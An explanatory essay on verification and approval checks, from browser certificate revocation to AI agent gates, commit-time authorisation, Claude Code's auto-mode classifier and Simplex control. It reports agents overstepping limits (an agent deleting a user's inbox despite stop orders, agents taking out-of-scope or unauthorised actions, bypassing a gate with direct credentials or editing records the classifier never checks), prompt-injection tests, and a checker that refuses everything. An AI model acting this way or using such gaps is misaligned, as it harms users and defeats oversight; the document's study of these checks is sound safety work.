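Web browsers' check for revoked certificates was usually quick enough but gave little protection. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site, so the authority can revoke the certificate by adding it to a signed public list. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) points out that copies of the certificate remain in use. A browser that receives one needs a way to find out that it is no longer valid.

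For years, the usual method was to ask the authority during the connection, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that successful queries took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, which is a noticeable delay for someone waiting for a page.

If a browser got no answer, it could reject the certificate (hard-fail, or fail-closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or fail-open). Langley wrote in ImperialViolet (2014) that "everyone does soft-fail", partly because under hard-fail a breakdown at one authority would cut people off from every site that relied on that authority.

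Soft-fail made the check largely useless against attackers. To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection, and anyone who can do that can usually also block the OCSP query. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The probability that a verdict arrives in time, one factor in the four-factor product, was high for connections in general but close to zero for the connections under attack, which are the ones that matter for stopping attackers.

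Faster servers could not solve the problem, because an attacker can block a fast answer as easily as a slow one. OCSP did become much faster, with a median time of about 20 milliseconds in later measurements at one American university. Website owners could choose a fail-closed version, called Must-Staple, in which the browser requires a recent signed confirmation that the certificate is still valid. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that Must-Staple never became popular, because a site could then go down whenever the authority's server did.

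The industry has since moved away from querying a server during the connection. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certification authority, announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would switch off its OCSP servers on 6 August of that year and rely on published lists. Firefox now checks certificates against revocation data stored on the user's device, using a system described in Mozilla's *CRLite*. The browser already has the data when the connection starts, so an attacker has no query to block at that point. Local checking also makes it more practical to fail closed, which Mozilla wants to do "to the greatest extent possible", according to *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*.

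The other replacement is a shorter certificate lifetime. A certificate contains its own expiry date, which the browser compares with the device's clock without contacting a server. According to *Upcoming Let's Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13*, Let's Encrypt has offered 45-day certificates to early adopters since 13 May 2026 and plans to cut its normal lifetime from 90 days to 45 over two years. It has also introduced certificates that last about six days. These contain no revocation addresses because, according to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, revocation has historically been unreliable.

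A short certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can misuse a stolen key, to six days, say, where the thief might previously have had up to 90, but it does not prevent the first misuse. Six days is still a long time for a bank's website, so short lifetimes protect less well than a working revocation check would, though better than a check that an attacker can switch off. The site still depends on the authority's servers for renewals, but if they fail it has days to try again, whereas Must-Staple could leave it much less time.

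### The inbox that an agent went on deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an AI agent from clearing out her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and told it not to act until she said so.

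This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. OpenClaw then used *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, and lost Yue's instruction to wait. The holding check she intended had existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and no software outside the model required her approval before a deletion. From then on, the only check was Yue watching from her phone while the agent worked.

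Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

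Yue noticed the problem within minutes, and her messages reached the conversation, but the stop order failed inside OpenClaw. The program had an emergency stop that bypassed the model, but it responded only if the whole message was the command "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the code before and after the repair. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match because of the second word. "Stop" alone would have worked, as several readers told Yue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

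OpenClaw therefore handled her orders like any other chat message. Under an earlier default setting, messages that arrived during a run waited in a queue until the run ended. If Yue's copy used that setting, her orders to stop would have stayed in the queue until the deletions finished. With a different setting, the model might have received them sooner, but the deletions would still have stopped only if the model followed them.

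The developers quickly added more phrases to the list, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. All three of Yue's orders would now work. But the program still compares the whole message with a fixed list, so an order worded in a way the developers did not foresee would fail, as Yue's did. The matching is strict because if any message containing "stop" ended the run, a request to find the nearest bus stop would end it too. A stop button avoids this trade-off, and OpenClaw's web interface has one, but Yue was using a messaging app.

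Ordinary messages now reach the model earlier. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a new default, "steer", which passes a message to the model before its next decision and may skip some commands that have not started. Commands already running still finish, so if the agent has started a single command that loops through the whole inbox, an ordinary message reaches the model only after the loop ends. To stop a run early, the user has to send a recognised stop phrase or have already chosen the "interrupt" setting, which makes any new message abort the current run.

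## Whether the verdict still holds when the action takes effect

A holding check always gives its verdict before the action takes effect, but the verdict can be out of date by then. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an AI agent that processes invoices. The application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, but the company blocks the vendor before the agent makes the change. The approval was correct when the application gave it, but it is now a stale verdict.

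An approval can also become outdated because someone changes the policy or withdraws the permission, or because the same command would now do something different. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw.

### A file name that points somewhere else

The classic case comes from Unix-style operating systems. Suppose a program with administrator rights saves a report for an ordinary user.

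1. The program asks the operating system whether the user may write to the file /tmp/report. The answer is yes.
2. The user replaces /tmp/report with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, in this case the system's password file.
3. The program opens /tmp/report, follows the link and writes to the password file with its administrator rights.

The answer in step 1 was correct for the file that had the name at the time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual repairs. One is to open the file once and use that open file for both the check and the write. The other is to combine the check and the write in one *atomic* operation, which nothing else can interrupt.

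### The gap in AI agents

A language model often needs several seconds to choose its next action, which leaves much more time for something to change. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it, then changed to $700 while the model was deciding. All ten agents failed. Three of them selected buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so a pop-up that covered a button didn't mislead them, but they still bought the ticket at $700.

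Jiang and colleagues then added a program to one agent that checked for changes to the page just before each action and aborted if it found any. All 14 test cases triggered the flaw without the program, and none did in ten runs each with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The program still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the action, because browsers offer no way to check a page and click on it in a single uninterruptible step. It can also stop an agent needlessly when an advertisement refreshes.

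An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), had less success with its defences. It found that 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks could go wrong if something changed between two of the agent's steps. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a weakness only from 12 to 8 percent. However, they cut the average gap between vulnerable steps from 1.8 seconds to 0.08, mainly by merging pairs of tools so that the model no longer had to run between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, included only these two studies of the flaw.

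The flaw has also occurred in released products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, would run a script its user had approved even if someone had rewritten the script since. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval had never covered what the product did. One product, for instance, hid some of a command's arguments from the person approving it, which checking again later would not have fixed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the flaw is across products.

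Telling an agent that its approval or the conditions behind it have changed helps, but not reliably. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the rule that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 trials per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions partway through. Without a notice, four of the models each completed the task by making an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 trials. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never, but Gemma 4 still did so 10 times and the small Qwen2.5 model 15 times. The provider of the fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused many of the requests. An owner can also withdraw permission after the agent last checks it, so even a perfectly obedient agent cannot prevent every unauthorised change by itself.

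Agents that share a resource can make each other's approvals out of date, even without an attacker. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks read the total as 9 and approve, which brings the team's spending to 11. In a test where 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, checks that were separate from the payment let about 80 through.

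### Salas's protocol

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes to take the power to act away from agents altogether. An agent may work for hours from old information, but it can only submit a proposal. A central service has the sole authority to turn it into an effect. Each proposal lists the policies, facts and permissions it depends on, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and verifier involved. The service then takes these steps:

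1. It identifies the submitter and checks that it may work on this task.
2. It looks up the current version of everything the proposal depends on.
3. It compares the model, prompt, tools and verifier with the versions now required.
4. If a change in any of these affects the task, it rejects the proposal as stale. The agent must update its information and redo the work.
5. Otherwise, it runs the current verifier on the proposal and its evidence.
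6. If the verifier finds a fault, the service rejects the proposal on the merits and orders rework, blocks the task or passes it to someone else.
7. If the verifier finds none, the service records its acceptance, a unique identifier for the effect and a command to carry it out, all in one atomic step.
8. A separate program carries out the command, and the service records the result.

A change elsewhere in the organisation doesn't make a proposal stale if the task doesn't depend on what changed. If a reply is lost and the agent submits the same proposal again, the identifier in step 7 lets the service return its earlier decision instead of, for example, paying twice.

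Salas took the basic idea from *optimistic concurrency control*, a database method that Kung and Robinson published in 1981. A transaction reads data and prepares its changes without locking out other transactions. Before it writes, the database checks whether another transaction has changed anything it read. If so, the database discards the prepared changes and the transaction starts again. Salas's stale rejection is the same step, except that it also applies when policies or model versions have changed. The verifier tests the proposal separately, since a proposal based on current information can still be bad.

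A database can discard a prepared change because nobody outside has seen it. A payment or an email reaches outsiders once it is sent, so the protocol works only with complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the check. The protocol also relies on each proposal's list of dependencies. If the list leaves out the vendor's status, the service won't detect that the company has blocked the vendor, unless the verifier happens to check that status.

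The protocol doesn't quite remove the gap either. Once the service has accepted a proposal in step 7, a later policy change doesn't make that decision stale, even if the command is still waiting to run. The protocol narrows the gap from the hours the agent may have spent on the work to the delay in carrying out the command, which someone still has to keep short.

### What happened when agents had their own credentials

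Salas tested what happens when an agent can bypass the service. In two of three setups, some actions used direct credentials for the outside system. In one of these two, a program also compared the service's records with the outside system's journal.

| Setup | Commands from the service | Effects outside | Effects that bypassed the service | Bypasses detected | Bypasses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
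| Everything through the service | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | None to prevent |
| Some direct credentials, no comparison | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Some direct credentials, with comparison | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The comparison found each bypass within about 60 to 130 milliseconds, but the effect had already happened, and undoing it would have required a compensating action. Without the comparison, the service's records looked complete even though they omitted eight effects. The bypasses never reached the verifier, so a better verifier would not have caught them.

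This was a small test by one author. All the programs ran on one computer and replayed recorded proposals from a language model, and Salas designed the outside journal to be complete. The test shows that the parts can work together, but not how often agents would bypass such a service in a company or whether a real journal would record every bypass.

### Tying an approval to one action

Many systems will keep using approvals that an agent can carry around. Such an approval is safer if it covers only one exact action, expires, can be used only once and can be revoked.

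An approval for changing ticket 42 should not work for ticket 99. Santos-Grueiro's design therefore ties each approval to the target, the operation and a digest of the request's contents, a short code that changes if the contents change. The facts behind an approval must also all hold for that same approval. Suppose a ticket is now at version 8. One approval is still valid but covers version 7, and another covers version 8 but the owner has revoked it. A check that looks separately for a valid approval and one for the current version finds both, although no valid approval covers version 8.

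Choosing which facts to include is harder. *Matoi* (2026) describes a configuration update that adds a data export to a customer-support operation without changing its name. Voiding every approval after every update would be safe, but people or programs would have to repeat a lot of work. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) measured this trade-off for claims about software, such as that the tests pass. Tying each claim to the whole code base meant that every change voided every claim. Tying it only to the part of the code it was about missed between 23 and 68 percent of the claims that needed a new check. Including everything that part depended on avoided those misses, and required new checks for 7.9 to 81.9 percent of claims, depending on the project.

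An expiry time limits how stale an approval can get, but a fixed limit ignores how fast things are changing. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate a separate limit for each approval:

time limit = distance from the safety threshold / recent average change per step

If a network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets, now loses 6 percent, and that figure has been changing by about 1 percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. In five simulated systems, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later. The estimated time limits reduced this to between 0 and 1.8 percent. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues also compared performance, their method did not reduce it on average, while a fixed deadline noticeably did. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because a sudden jump in the measured value can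 cross the threshold before the approval expires.

Making each approval valid for only one use prevents an agent from repeating an approved payment. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the program marks the approval as used before it starts the action. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, even if the action never happened. Someone may have to approve the action again, but a retry cannot use the old approval to make a second payment.

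An approval can be withdrawn too late to stop the action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives each approval the number of the current "authority epoch". When that number changes, the component that enforces approvals rejects those with the old number. This works only if nothing can change between the component's check and the action. Santos-Grueiro tested a program that read the approval again just before changing a ticket. It stopped every change when the owner had withdrawn approval before the second reading, but none when the owner withdrew it just afterward.

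A service that holds both the approval and the ticket can check the approval and change the ticket in one atomic step. If two services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change, which the ticket service uses up as it makes the change. This prevented the unauthorised changes in the test, but a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval first. A ten-second reservation can therefore allow a change almost ten seconds after revocation. A shorter reservation narrows that gap but may expire before the agent can use it.

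*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) combines most of these remedies under the name "execution finality". A protected component, possibly in special hardware, approves one exact action. A second component, located where the action would take effect, then rechecks the approval's contents, destination, expiry and revocation status, and blocks the action if it cannot confirm them. Das has posted three versions as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. They are one person's proposals and have no official standing. The latest expires on 13 March 2027 and, like other Internet-Drafts, may be cited only as "work in progress".

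### The price of rejecting stale work

Under Salas's protocol, an agent whose proposal is stale has to do the work again, and it may fail again for the same reason. Suppose relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, a task takes T hours, and the agent learns of changes only when it submits. Then:

Chance that an attempt is still current = e^(−λT)

Average number of attempts = e^(λT)

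If a relevant change occurs every five hours on average, a one-hour task needs about 1.2 attempts and a ten-hour task needs about 7.4, or 74 hours of work. If the agent learned of each change and restarted immediately, the ten-hour task would take about 32 hours on average. Salas also suggests intermediate checkpoints, which let an agent keep some of its earlier work.

Competition for the same record makes this worse. When Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs try to change one ticket at once, with enough time to use their reservations, only one succeeded in each round. Its change gave the ticket a new version number and made the other 15 approvals stale.

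Reserving what an approval depends on can avoid some of the waste. Peng and Wu tested this with a transfer that waited one second for simulated human approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one that needed the same budget arrived.

| Method | Unrelated transfers during the wait | Rival transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | None went through | Waited | Went through |
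| Check the budget again after approval | All 16 went through | Went through | Refused |
| Lock only this budget | All 16 went through | Waited about a second, then refused | Went through |
| Reserve the amount | All 16 went through | Refused at once | Went through |

Checking again prevented overspending, but the person's approval then had no effect. Reserving the money while the person decided kept the approval usable, but it meant refusing a competing request that could have used the money if the person had said no. Reservations suit budgets and stock, which a system can set aside, but nobody can reserve a market price or a vendor's good standing.

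If the central service fails, agents can keep preparing proposals, but none can take effect. Salas accepts this fail-closed behaviour and recommends backup servers. The alternative is to let local gateways approve actions using stored copies of the rules, which brings back the problem of stale information. Salas tried this too, and it worked while the clocks were accurate. But when one gateway's clock was too far off, a version that relied only on the clock let an action through about 26 milliseconds before the new rules were due to apply.

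## Automated checks by rules, classifiers and takeover systems

Salas's central service, the only component that can turn a proposal into an effect, follows a design from 1972. In a planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and everything they might read or change, and checks every access against the rules. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

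- Every access must go through it (complete mediation).
- The programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

People can read a list of payment limits and confirm that a short program applies it. A language model with billions of parameters can also serve as a check, but its owner has to measure how often it makes mistakes, because nobody can read the parameters and prove that it won't make any.

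### Gates built from rules

Several recent designs put a reference monitor between an AI agent and its tools. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes one that works in four steps:

1. The gate rewrites the requested action in a standard form, so that two differently written requests for the same email get the same verdict.
2. It compares the action with the current policy and the state of the system, then permits, denies or defers it. A deferred action waits for a person.
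3. If the verdict is to permit, the gate signs a permission tied to that exact request.
4. The program that carries out actions refuses any request without a valid permission.

The last step provides complete mediation, because an agent that skips the gate and calls a tool directly has no permission to show. The gate also fails closed. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, it denied or deferred every action.

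Rules of this kind are fast. On one desktop computer, the median decision took about 2 milliseconds, and 95 percent took less than 10. Fatmi also reports that none of 10,000 direct tool calls got through, nor any of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a new request. But this conflicts with the paper's figure for "coverage", the share of execution attempts that did not run without a valid permission, which was 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to simulated faults and deliberately malformed requests, but that doesn't explain why any attempt ran without a valid permission. Someone outside Faramesh Labs, where Fatmi works, should repeat the test.

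Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, adds a signature from whoever is responsible for the agent. A *mandate* is a digitally signed document that lists which tools the agent may use, with what limits, for how long and on whose behalf. For example, it might let an agent pay suppliers on a fixed list up to €500 at a time, and require a person's confirmation up to €5,000. A proxy compares each tool call with the mandate:

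- It permits the call if the mandate covers it and lets it run automatically.
- It escalates the call to a person if the mandate covers it but requires confirmation.
- It denies everything else, including calls under an expired mandate, calls with a signature it cannot verify and calls to unknown tools.

The tools accept connections only from the proxy. An agent that passes work to another agent can narrow the mandate but not widen it. Racioppi keeps the rule language simple (equality, lists, number ranges and a few similar tests) so that a person can explain each decision in a line or so. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no results.

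Neither gate checks whether an action is a good idea. The agent in the example could pay a listed supplier €400 for goods that never arrived. Fatmi writes that Faramesh does not cover whether the agent's intentions are correct, and Racioppi writes that the constraints "bound authority, not judgment".

### A rules file compared with a gate

Many software teams rely on something weaker, a text file of rules in the project folder that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with an enforced gate. Four coding agents worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts switched off. Three of them, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, also faced four situations that invited them to overstep:

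- The approved route for a request refused it, while an older route marked "do not use" would have worked.
- A powerful access token lay in a file the agent didn't need, and a document described a destructive command.
- Text planted in the project told the agent to send its own token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

In the first three situations, Dhuri could put a simple program in front of the test service to block requests on a fixed list. Agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind this gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were runs of OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests, seven of which came from a single run. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file with no relevant rule. The service refused them in three of those seven runs.

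The study shows that the gate worked but provides little evidence about the rules file. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, all the runs in these three situations were behind the gate, both with and without the rules file. Dhuri could count attempts but could not see what the agents would have done without the gate, and three attempts against two is no evidence of a difference. With 15 runs per condition in each situation, the study was also too small to support conclusions about these situations. One result hints that the file mattered. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the token it had found. In the five runs with the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

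The file also had an effect Dhuri had not planned. One of its rules required certain requests to carry a key that prevents duplicate processing. Codex CLI applied this rule to requests for which the task hadn't asked for a key, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The effect of a written rule therefore depends on how each agent interprets it, whereas the gate applied the same list to all of them. The gate's weakness is that someone had to know the forbidden routes in advance.

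### Claude Code's auto mode

A *classifier* can judge actions that nobody has listed. The best-documented example for AI agents is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode launched as a preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

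Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's tool calls into three tiers:

| Tier | Tool calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other calls that change nothing, and calls that the user's own settings allow | They run without the classifier |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | They run without the classifier, because the user can review the edits through version control |
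| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and files outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks them |

Users often give their agent broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode suspends these permissions because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Leaving out the explanations means the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the results protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. But the classifier therefore lacks some facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier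 cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

For each call, the model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If this fast filter lets the call through, it runs. If not, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
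|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the calls that the fast filter flagged, so it can release actions but never catch new ones. Adding it can only lower the false block rate and raise the miss rate. Let m and f be the miss rate and false block rate of the fast filter, and let a and b be the shares of flagged dangerous actions and flagged harmless actions that the reasoning stage releases. Then:

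Miss rate of both stages = m + (1 − m) × a

False block rate of both stages = f × (1 − b)

Anthropic's figures imply that the reasoning stage clears about 95 percent of the false alarms (b ≈ 0.95), but also about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught (a ≈ 0.11).

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless calls. The two stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless calls. Using both stages would therefore miss about one more dangerous call but avoid more than 800 false blocks. That seems worth it for ordinary programming, but not if a single miss could destroy a company's records.

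The 17 percent is also a rough number, since it corresponds to about nine of 52 actions. Even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. They weren't random, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

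A blocked agent receives the reason and may try another approach. This reduces the harm from false blocks but also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Anthropic later reported lower miss rates on other tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In a study that compared it with human reviewers, it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In another evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.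 But on average only 0.09 percent succeeded without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resist such attacks.

### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many are deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when only some of those jobs are the user's own. An answer key lists exactly which items the agent may touch.

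In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them on items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 actions (81 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20 percent).

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The benchmark keeps its lists of jobs and files as records inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record instead, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. All 51 unsafe edits of this kind went through. This failure of complete mediation probably matters less in projects that contain only source code, where a bad edit changes nothing outside the project until someone runs or publishes the code.

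The classifier still missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, or 70 percent. Ji and colleagues explain that Anthropic's test used cases from real work in which an agent had gone too far, while AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden items side by side and leaves the boundary unclear. They present their result as evidence that miss rates depend heavily on the workload, not as a refutation of Anthropic's figure. In their study, a language model decided which actions were unsafe, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions they checked.

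Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a more specific reason. They ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents with automatic approval, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions the agents proposed outside the permitted set, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For instance, the answer key might include a rule that users may delete only their own files, although nobody had told the agent or the checker.

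Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and reran the checkers on the recorded actions. They also reran them without the rule, because a checker's answers can vary between runs.

| Checker | Missed in the original run | Missed when repeated | Missed with the rule stated | False blocks, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42%, 2% |
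| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29%, 2% |

Within each row, stating the rule reduced both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

Stronger checker models did not improve the detection of out-of-scope actions. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 such actions, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached its reasoning stage. Claude Code fails closed, treating each refusal as a block, so false blocks on a set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

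Some errors remained even when the rule was stated. In one run, the Codex checker gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation, yet approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. The checker had identified the lack of authorisation but gave more weight to the low risk.

The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the rules stated. A written instruction can thus prevent many bad proposals from an agent that is trying to help, but a gate is still needed for an agent that ignores or misreads the instruction. Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, however, so the rules were complete and correct, whereas a real user would have to think of them first.

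### What the user wanted

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no check can verify that an action matches what the user wanted. A system can predict that a purchase will stay within budget and afterwards confirm that it did, but it can't confirm that the purchase matched the user's intent, because nobody can observe that intent. Feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge an action partly by how it turned out and often accept results they didn't ask for. Without a reliable record of when a classifier was right, designers have no sound way to decide how confident it must be before it lets an action through.

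Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules separately from an estimate of intent, and to state how uncertain that estimate is. The harder an action is to reverse, the more confidence the system should require.

This seems right for borderline cases such as "clean up the PR", but too strong as a general claim. Someone whose agent has deleted a production database can usually say with certainty that they didn't want that. The results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that many apparent problems of intent come from unstated rules, and users can partly solve these by stating the rules.

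Rules can also exclude the worst outcomes without any estimate of intent, and Bhatia and Neuman themselves keep fixed gates outside the model in their design. In Claude Code, an organisation can set "deny" rules alongside the classifier. According to Anthropic, these rules block an action before it reaches the classifier, nobody lower in the organisation can override them, and they apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. The classifier also has a category of "hard denies", actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. That protection is weaker because the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

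A deny rule blocks only the methods it covers, so an agent may still cause the same effect another way. A ban on the command that cancels jobs would not have stopped the agents in AmPermBench from editing the list of jobs. Giving the agent credentials that cannot cancel other people's jobs is safer, because the system then refuses the attempt whichever method the agent uses.

Rules may also disrupt ordinary work less than classifiers do. *Parallax* (2026) tested a layered system on 50 legitimate actions, such as building software and sending email. The fixed rules and simple heuristics blocked none. With a classifier active for every type of action, the system blocked 18, and the classifier caused 14 of those blocks. Its developers had trained it to recognise prompt injection in text, and it mistook ordinary file and email commands for attacks. The default settings, which passed such commands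 to another evaluator, produced no false blocks.

Even a correct refusal can do harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve an apartment and then asks the letting agency's agent to collect the documents, but that agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit.

### Taking over instead of refusing

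Where halting is unsafe, as with an aircraft in flight, some physical machines have a check that can take control instead. The standard design is called *Simplex*. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and Sha explained its reasoning in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
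- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.
- A switch decides which of the two is in control.

Engineers first work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. The switch leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the machine will be inside this region at the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

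Suppose the complex controller drives a car towards a wall and the simple controller can only brake. At speed v and braking rate a, the car needs v²/2a to stop. If the switch checks every t seconds, the car may also travel v × t before the next check. The switch must therefore act when:

distance to the wall ≤ v²/2a + v × t

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the limit is 25 + 2 = 27 metres. The formula assumes the car doesn't speed up between checks. At 40 metres the switch does nothing, even if the complex controller is steering the car straight at the wall, because the controller may still turn or brake.

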